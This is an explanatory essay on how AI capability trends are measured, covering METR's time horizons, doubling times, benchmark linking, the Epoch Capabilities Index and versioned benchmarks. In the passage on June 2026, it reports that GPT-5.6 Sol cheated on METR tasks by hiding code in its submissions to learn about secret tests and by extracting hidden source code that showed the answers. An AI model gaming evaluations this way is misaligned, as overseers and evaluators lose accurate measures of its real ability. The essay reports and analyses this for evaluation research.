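The first version, from March 2025, had to cover six years of models. The earliest, GPT-2, could barely write a coherent paragraph, while the latest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could write complex programs. No single benchmark was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so METR combined three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes. The easiest set has 66 single-step software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most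 experts can make progress in eight hours. HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, fills most of the range between them.

### From human times to a fitted curve

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish the tasks as quickly as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. The ordinary average would be two and a half. When METR has no reliable timings for a task, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

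*The latest AI scaling graph*, by the psychologist and AI critic Marcus, describes one of the longer tasks, which is to write software that matches payments from different time zones and in different currencies without processing any of them twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and the recorded time for a human to complete the task is 23 hours and 37 minutes.

METR starts testing a new model with elicitation on a small development set. Its staff choose a harness, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate test set.

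Next, the staff look for cheating. They use language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and they flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. The staff also check that the agent had enough tokens to finish. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

The results are now a list of successes and failures on tasks of known length. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

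P = sigmoid(b(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

P is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. The fitting program chooses two numbers for each model, the horizon h and the steepness b, to match the results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and P is one half. Every doubling of t lowers that expression by 1. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a b of 0.6, the curve gives:

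| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. The sigmoid equals 0.8 when x is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Setting b(log₂ h − log₂ t) equal to 1.39 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.39/b)

With h = 60 and b = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 60 × 2^(−2.31), or about 12 minutes. If b stays at 0.6 from model to model, the 80% horizon is always about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. If b changes, the two horizons can change at different rates. A later model with a b of 0.4 and double the 50% horizon, 120 minutes, would have a slightly shorter 80% horizon of about 11 minutes.

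Tasks of the same length can differ widely in difficulty for an agent. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in the first version. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Two task suites and a correction

METR calls its original series Time Horizon 1.0. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human time of another 53, in some cases because agents could cheat easily or the scoring was wrong. The change moved the horizons of models that had not themselves changed:

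| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1, January 2026 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR had also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source system from AISI. To separate the effect of the software from the effect of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while o3's was 94 in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. METR also ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, and there the horizons were almost the same, at 116 and 119 minutes for o3. It concluded that new tasks and chance explain most of the changes in the table.

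None of these figures include a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026. The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitting program from choosing extreme values. Too strong a penalty makes the curve too flat, and if a model solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours before the correction and 12 hours after it.

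*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the series as it stood a month after the correction. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, o1 of 40 minutes, GPT-5 of 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 of 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, for which Metavert gives a horizon of at least 16 hours. These values belong on a separate chart from the January values, because comparing the January value for Opus 4.5 with the corrected one for Opus 4.6 would mix a change in the fitting with a change in the models.

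The chart also leaves out some leading models. METR says it has limited capacity and doesn't aim for a complete record. In early September 2026, the chart still had no horizons for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7, so a flat stretch at the end could simply mean that METR had not tested the latest models.

### How fast the horizon doubles

To find the doubling time between two models, divide the number of days between their releases by the number of doublings:

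doubling time = days / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

In the January table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes. GPT-5, released 164 days later, has a horizon of 214 minutes, an increase of 1.83 doublings, or one every 89 days. Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has a horizon of 320 minutes, an increase of 2.42 doublings, or one every 113 days. Moving the endpoint by less than four months lengthens the estimated doubling time by about a quarter.

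The choice of task suite can determine whether progress appears to speed up or slow down. In version 1.1, the doubling time rises from 89 days between Sonnet and GPT-5 to 188 days between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, an apparent sharp slowdown in late 2025. In version 1.0, it falls from 126 to 102 days over the same periods, an apparent speedup. Neither pattern is well supported, because the 95% range for GPT-5's time horizon in version 1.1 runs from 117 to 480 minutes.

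A line fitted through many models depends less on any one of them. METR fits it to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. Its results depend on the starting year:

| Models since | Version 1.0 (days) | Version 1.1, January 2026 (days) | Yearly growth, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17 times |

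The newer suite shortens the doubling time since 2023 because it lowered the horizons of the GPT-4 models at the start of the period and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 at the end. METR calls this 20% faster progress, though a 21% shorter doubling time means 26% more doublings in a year. METR suspects that the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two versions may measure slightly different things.

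The first row is not independent confirmation, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from version 1.0. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available. Others had been far behind the leaders when they came out, so they would hardly have affected the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness, so METR kept their old horizons and fitted the trend since 2019 to a mixture of old and new estimates. The oldest points are identical in both versions, and they strongly influence the slope because they lie so far from the rest.

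The measured time horizons of both versions of GPT-4 fell when METR retested them on the new suite, and those of older models might have fallen too. If GPT-2's true horizon on the new suite were half the old estimate, there would be 13.6 doublings instead of 12.6 in the roughly 2,475 days between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time would drop from 196 days to about 182, so a fairly large error in the oldest estimates would change the long-run trend only modestly. But a trend line that combines estimates from both suites can't show whether growth before 2023 followed the same pattern on the new tasks as on the old ones.

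Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

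This could make the recent acceleration look larger than it was. The leading models crossed most of the flat stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of 4 minutes, and o1, which reached 40 minutes in December 2024. But from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. Even at 5 hours, the bottom of METR's range for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be 4.8 months, still well below the seven months of the original trend. The flat stretch can't explain that growth, since all of it was on longer tasks.

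AISI runs a similar series for hacking. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found that recent models had risen above the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. It also put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, close to the 129 days (95% range 104 to 158) that Metavert reports for METR's own fit after the correction. The cyber series helps check whether METR's choice of tasks produced the rapid growth. But METR's suite also contains cybersecurity tasks, and both series use exercises with clear criteria for success, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

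### Where the tasks run out

METR can locate the point at which an agent succeeds half the time only if the agent often fails some of the tasks. Version 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. This narrowed the range for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering its upper limit from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and its 95% range was 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher quoted by Lee, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

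Since May, METR's chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The fitted curve shows why. Suppose that b is 0.6 and the longest tasks in a suite take a human 16 hours. The agent's success rate on those tasks then implies the following horizon:

| Success on 16-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 26 hours |
| 70% | 43 hours |
| 80% | 79 hours |
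| 90% | 203 hours |

If the suite had ten of these tasks, solving eight instead of seven would raise the horizon from 43 to 79 hours. Both numbers come from extending the curve beyond the longest task, so nobody would have observed the agent on a task of either length.

The first version had the same weakness at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could raise a horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity or machine-learning tasks, which AI companies have commercial reasons to train on. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but companies can still train on similar ones.

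In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

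METR estimated the horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheated runs. The lowest estimate comes from counting them all as failures, and the highest from counting them all as successes. If b were 0.6, these horizons would correspond to success rates of about 43%, 78% and 92% on 16-hour tasks.

Scoring cheated runs as failures makes sense for measuring how much legitimate work the agent completed. It probably underestimates the agent's ability, though, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Scoring them as successes credits the model with tasks it may have been unable to solve. METR notes that the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats. Rewording them could therefore change the measured horizon even if the model stays the same. Better detection could also make a newer model look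 worse than an older one whose cheating went unnoticed.

METR did this evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. The summary may therefore leave things out, although METR still reported the cheating.

METR next responded to the ceiling with a larger update on 20 November 2026. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined public models' ability to do AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

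The update also includes more open-ended work, where the models did worse. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. It isn't obvious how to place such results on a curve of success against time, because these tasks are hard because of the judgment they require, and more hours might not help. Even for tasks that do fit the curve, the new suite starts another version of the series, separate from version 1.1.

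### Whose working time

The scale depends on human timings, and few exist for long tasks. In version 1.1, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the whole measure relies on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

METR replies that its contractors are skilled professionals, but accepts that their times are probably too long for many purposes. Contractors are new to the code, so they take longer than employees who work on it every day. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

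If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time doesn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

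METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, so a task that several experts failed can have the same recorded time as one that everyone finished. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may therefore be underestimating the agents, though the contractors' unfamiliarity with the code has the opposite effect.

Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time. For example, METR might have given the harder tasks to stronger people. Suppose the recorded times were therefore correct for one-minute tasks but only half the typical expert's time for 16-hour tasks. Going from one minute to 16 hours would then take 10.9 true doublings instead of the measured 9.9, and the real doubling time would be about 9% shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the necessary data.

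Marcus rejects the premise that human time can measure difficulty for an AI. The concern is reasonable, because a computer can multiply large numbers instantly and still fail at things people find easy. The most direct evidence on this is Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks. Tasks that take humans longer are generally harder for AIs too, except in the range from 2 to 30 minutes. This pattern may not hold for work unlike METR's tasks.

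### Half the time

A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for most jobs. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a graph based on it doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. He adds that Mythos Preview had not exhausted METR's tasks, because it would still have plenty of room to improve under a higher standard.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% time horizon of about 4 hours, which is well within the range that METR's tasks cover. An 80% series can therefore continue for some time after the tasks have become too short to measure the 50% horizon.

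Horizons at much higher success rates are difficult to measure. In the example with a 60-minute horizon and a b of 0.6, the 95% horizon is 2 minutes and the 99% horizon is 18 seconds. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that short tasks are harder to design and time. A few impossible tasks would also prevent every agent from reaching 99%.

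METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. In early 2026, readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons* questioned this after noticing that Claude Opus 4.6 was far above the trend at 50% but close to it at 80%. The difference may come from noise in the 50% estimate, which depends on the longest and scarcest tasks. It may also be that newer models' success rates really do fall more slowly as tasks get longer, which would mean that agents have started to complete some very long tasks without becoming much more reliable on shorter ones.

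The commenters also discussed how reliable a model must be to be useful. A 50% success rate can be valuable if the user can check the result easily and a failure does no harm, as is often true of software with good tests and backups, but it is of little use for steering a ship. Cost matters as well. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement.

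### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's paper lists systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes. A program can score every task, so the tasks leave little room for judgment. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to economise on a limited resource or face severe consequences for a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers.

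METR agrees that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every eight-hour job. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* also found a growth rate similar to METR's but different horizons for individual models, using an independent set of machine-learning tasks. Its horizons double every 4.8 months (range 3.8 to 5.8), which is compatible with METR's doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. However, its horizon for GPT-4 is 24 minutes, about six times METR's figure, and its horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, about three times METR's. Saying that a model has a 12-hour horizon is therefore incomplete without naming the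 task suite. The growth rate seems more consistent across benchmarks, at least technical ones.

Naam estimates from company data that agents doing real work inside AI companies succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. He calculates that the benchmark trend overstates the real horizon by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google.

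Those factors compare real work with a projection, because Naam estimated the newest models' METR horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The OpenAI gap is a factor of 15 when measured against the 4 hours for Mythos Preview. Naam also reports an estimate that an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. If so, much of the gap could arise because newcomers take longer than experts to do the same work.

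The Russian technology site iXBT reported OpenAI's latest figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%.

A rough version of METR's curve can be drawn through each pair of numbers by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of each range:

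| | March 2026 | November report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| b | 0.69 | 0.46 |

Two points are a weak basis for fitting a curve, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the 80% estimate for November matches Naam's. The table also shows how he can report slow progress while success rates rise quickly. Agents improved greatly on long tasks, which more than doubled the 50% horizon, but the curve also became flatter, so the 80% horizon barely moved.

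A flat curve means that task length is a poor guide to whether the agent will succeed. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is consistent with this: agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures would understate the agents' progress if staff now delegate harder work, and overstate it if staff have learned to avoid the kinds of task that fail. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but this requires tasks that are much tidier than the actual work.

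## Continuing a trend when the old tasks are solved or replaced

Few benchmarks last as long as the trends they are meant to measure. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models solve nearly every task. Testers then need new tasks, and they also have to replace tasks that prove faulty or whose answers have leaked.

### Flat tops, false jumps and breaks

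Saturation flattens the top of a curve even if models keep improving at the same rate. Suppose the best model's odds, the number of successes per failure, triple every year. As the odds rise from 1 to 3, 9, 27 and 81, the model's score rises from 50% to 75%, 90%, 96% and 99%. The yearly gain shrinks from 25 points to about 2, so a plot of the scores shows a slowdown even though the odds are growing at a constant rate. Broken tasks, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, make the curve flatten at a lower score.

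Contamination can produce a false jump in the trend. Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 200 tasks leak into a new model's training data. A model that would otherwise solve half the tasks now solves all 40 leaked ones and half of the other 160, so it scores 60% instead of 50%. If the next developer filters the leaked tasks out of its training data, its model may score lower even if it is equally capable.

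Replacing tasks creates a break in the trend. The company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. On 1 September 2026, it gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had measured (Artificial Analysis, 2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the newer Fable 5.2 topped the same index in November with 65. Artificial Analysis had changed the index since September, so the two scores can't be used to tell which model is better. Version 5.0 of the index combines nine evaluations, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0.

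### Linking two task sets

The simplest remedy is to run some models on both the old tasks and the new ones. In this invented example, models A, B and C attempt both sets, while the newest model, D, attempts only the new one:

| Model | Old tasks | Odds | New tasks | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 10% | 1/9 |
| B | 80% | 4 | 31% | 4/9 |
| C | 90% | 9 | 50% | 1 |
| D | not run | – | 75% | 3 |

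The odds of A, B and C are all nine times lower on the new tasks. D's odds on the old tasks would therefore be about 3 × 9, or 27, which corresponds to a score of 96%. This conversion doesn't work with percentage points, because C scored 40 points lower on the new tasks, and adding 40 points to D's 75% would give an impossible 115%.

Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns equal ratios into equal distances. On the old scale, the four models are at 0, 1.4, 2.2 and 3.3. An analyst can place any later model on this scale without running the old tasks, by taking the logarithm of its odds on the new tasks and adding ln 9, or 2.2. When the new set saturates, the analyst can link it to a third in the same way, although each link adds some error.

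### Too few linking models, or all of one kind

Suppose C is the only linking model and each set has 100 tasks. The standard error of a log odds is approximately

1/√(np(1 − p))

where n is the number of tasks and p is the score. This gives 0.33 for C's 90% on the old tasks and 0.20 for its 50% on the new ones. The error of the link is √(0.33² + 0.20²), or 0.39. If the best model's odds triple every year, a year's progress is ln 3, or 1.1, so a typical error would misplace every later model by about a third of a year. With four such models and independent errors, the standard error would halve. Most of it comes from the old tasks, because C is so close to the top that a few lucky successes change its odds considerably. Last year's best model is therefore a poor choice as the only link.

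Adding linking models doesn't help if they all share the same peculiarity. Suppose they all come from one company, which trained them on tasks like the old ones but not on tasks like the new ones. Their odds of success fall by a factor of 27 from the old tasks to the new, instead of 9. The analyst overestimates how hard the new tasks are, and so places model D, from another company, too high by a factor of 3. That error is as large as D's real lead over C.

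Contamination has a similar effect. If the linking models have memorised some of the old answers, their scores on those tasks are too high and the new tasks look harder than they are. The error carries over to every later model's score, so the false jump stays in the series permanently.

Linking models also need to differ in ability. If they all scored about 90% on the old tasks and 50% on the new ones, the analyst would know how C compares on the two sets but not how quickly scores rise with ability on the new set. If the new tasks varied so much in difficulty that log odds rose only half as fast, D's lead over C would be 2.2 instead of 1.1, and the trend would be twice as steep. The scores of A and B rule out this possibility.

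Anthropic's internal capability index is only weakly linked to Epoch's public data. The index is based on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, the internal and public data overlap so little that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable to Epoch's.

### A Rosetta Stone for benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extend linking to a large table with many gaps. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the table. An early model and a recent one may have no benchmark in common, but other models and benchmarks can connect them. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

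score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. If they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope, α_b, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. It is high if the tasks are all about equally hard, and low if they range from easy to very hard.

A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. This takes seconds. The program doesn't use release dates or amounts of computing power, so the steady rise in capability over time was not built into the fit.

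Many scales fit the scores equally well. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a regularly updated version of the same method, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, according to Epoch AI. In Ho and colleagues' paper, these models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points.

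The index includes only models released in 2023 or later that have scores on at least four benchmarks. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, only the highest counts. Ho and colleagues also left out harnesses built specially for SWE-bench Verified, because few of them have scores on other benchmarks and they could misrepresent a model's general capability.

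Taking the highest score could tilt the trend upwards, because recent models often have more settings to try than older ones did.

Epoch AI also adjusts scores for guessing and for known errors in the tasks:

adjusted score = (score − guessing rate)/(highest possible score − guessing rate)

If scores are rescaled so that random guessing gives 0% and the highest possible score gives 100%, a raw score of 40% on a test with four options per question becomes 20%. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems, had errors in 43% of the questions in its three easier tiers, so the highest possible score there is 57% and a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. Epoch treats the corrected version as a separate benchmark and, if a model has attempted both, counts only its score on the corrected version. No model links the two versions directly as a result, so they have to be linked through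 other benchmarks.

The resulting capabilities match METR's time horizons fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula, in which the horizon is in minutes, to about 60% of the models that had both measurements:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

It explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon across the data. It gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, compared with 5.4 minutes and 2.3 hours in METR's original series.

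The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less reliable because nearly all models score close to zero on them, where large differences in capability barely change the score. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

### Testing for an acceleration

A common scale lets researchers test whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues first tried their method on simulated data, where they knew whether it had. They fitted two straight lines to the capabilities of the leading models and let the program choose the date where the lines meet. They counted it as an acceleration if the second slope was at least twice the first. With moderate noise, the method detected a real doubling of speed within two or three months. But when the simulated models had not sped up at all, it gave a false positive 38% of the time on average.

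On the real data, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold. Given the false alarms, this result is weak evidence by itself.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more demanding test. The test fits eight kinds of curve to the early part of a series, including a single straight line and several that bend upwards, and checks how well each predicts the following six months. It then adds the next data point and repeats. The best predictor for the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of maths benchmarks was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models such as o1 and one for all other models. Across the three, reasoning models progressed about two to three times as fast as other models.

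These results aren't fully independent, because most of the maths benchmarks also count towards the ECI. A fourth series, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch suggests developers have not focused their training on this kind of work. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Epoch warns that the acceleration may be limited to fields such as maths and programming, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily train models.

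### The current trend, and how much of it comes from agents

The ECI of the leading models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, according to Epoch AI. The rate for models without reasoning was 6 points a year. An earlier analysis split the data by date instead and found about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, the time horizon would double about every four months at 14 points a year.

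| Model | Released | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

GPT-5 has no range because its score is 150 by definition. The last two models' ranges overlap almost completely, so the order of two successive record-holders is often uncertain even when the trend is clear.

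Every update re-estimates the whole series, so a model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. GPT-5.6 Sol has a score of 161.1 in the edition used for the table above and 162 in another. The set of benchmarks also changes, and Epoch AI listed 41 in June 2026 and 59 in September. An analyst should therefore take the whole series from one edition rather than add a new value to an old chart.

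About 18 of the 59 benchmarks test agents, depending on what counts as an agent. These include SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0, OSWorld, Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons. The others mostly test maths, knowledge, language and puzzles, so the ECI trend is not specifically a trend in agentic capability.

The 30% share doesn't measure how much agent tasks influence the newest models' scores. Old question-and-answer tests on the list, such as HellaSwag and MMLU, can no longer separate leading models, so those models' scores depend more on harder benchmarks. The influence of agent tasks also depends on which benchmarks a model has attempted. Epoch's software engineering index may be a better guide to coding agents, but it leaves out other agentic work.

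### What one number hides

Two models can have similar scores on the index but very different strengths. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 leads on the software-engineering index, by 167 to 164. Astra's overall lead comes partly from maths, where it scores 170. Someone choosing a coding agent from the overall ranking would pick the model that scores lower on coding.

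Ho and colleagues found similar differences by looking for scores that their equation predicts badly. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The equation still predicts most scores well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

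The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double the weight of its tasks, even though the tasks and answers would be the same. Developers can also train for popular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the index understates how far behind those models are. The index doesn't include speed or price.

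A high score doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on actual tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

The index works because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. Companies may improve each field separately, for example by buying training data for it, and make sure every new model improves in most fields. Alternatively, models may have an underlying general ability, somewhat like IQ in humans. Epoch suggests this could reflect the longest text over which a model can reason coherently.

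The explanation matters for any task that the benchmarks don't cover. If companies improve each field separately, a rising index is little evidence of progress on work that nobody has trained the models to do. If there is a general ability, progress should carry over to that work. Epoch leaves the question open. Its one piece of evidence for a general ability is that models have improved at puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret, and developers seem unlikely to have trained them on that game. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML is some evidence that companies improve each field separately.

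### Benchmarks that never stay fixed

Linking treats each set of tasks as finished. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* instead proposes correcting the tasks continually and updating the old results to match. It argues that agent tasks have become too complicated to get right before release. A typical task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code. Benchmark builders have had little reason to make frequent repairs, because they want AI companies to adopt their work and don't want to advertise its flaws. Users don't want to keep track of many versions.

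The team borrows a numbering system from software development. What happens to the old runs of a task depends on what has changed:

| Kind of change | Example | Old runs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | An edit that doesn't meaningfully affect scores | Keep the result |
| Minor | A correction to a grader that runs separately from the agent | Grade the saved work again |
| Major | A significant change to the agent's environment | Run the agent again |

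Suppose a leaderboard covers 30 agents, each run five times on each of 100 tasks, for 15,000 runs in total. A new version corrects the grader for 10 tasks and changes the environment of 5 others. The team would regrade 1,500 saved runs, repeat 750, and keep the other 12,750. Regrading costs almost nothing, but it is possible only if the team saved the agents' work.

Every changed task must pass several checks. A program that submits the known solution must get full marks, and one that does nothing must get none. Testers also tell an agent to cheat and confirm that it fails.

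When a benchmark's tasks change, a score means little without a version number. Suppose every agent on the leaderboard solves the same 40 of 100 tasks, and the team removes them. An agent that scored 70% now scores 50%, and one that scored 55% now scores 25%. Their gap has grown from 15 points to 25 without any change in either agent. The leaderboard remains consistent because the team recalculates every score, but the figures in old papers and announcements stay as they were. Outside users also adopt new versions at different times. Epoch's September list has Terminal-Bench 2.0, while version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index uses Terminal-Bench 4.0.

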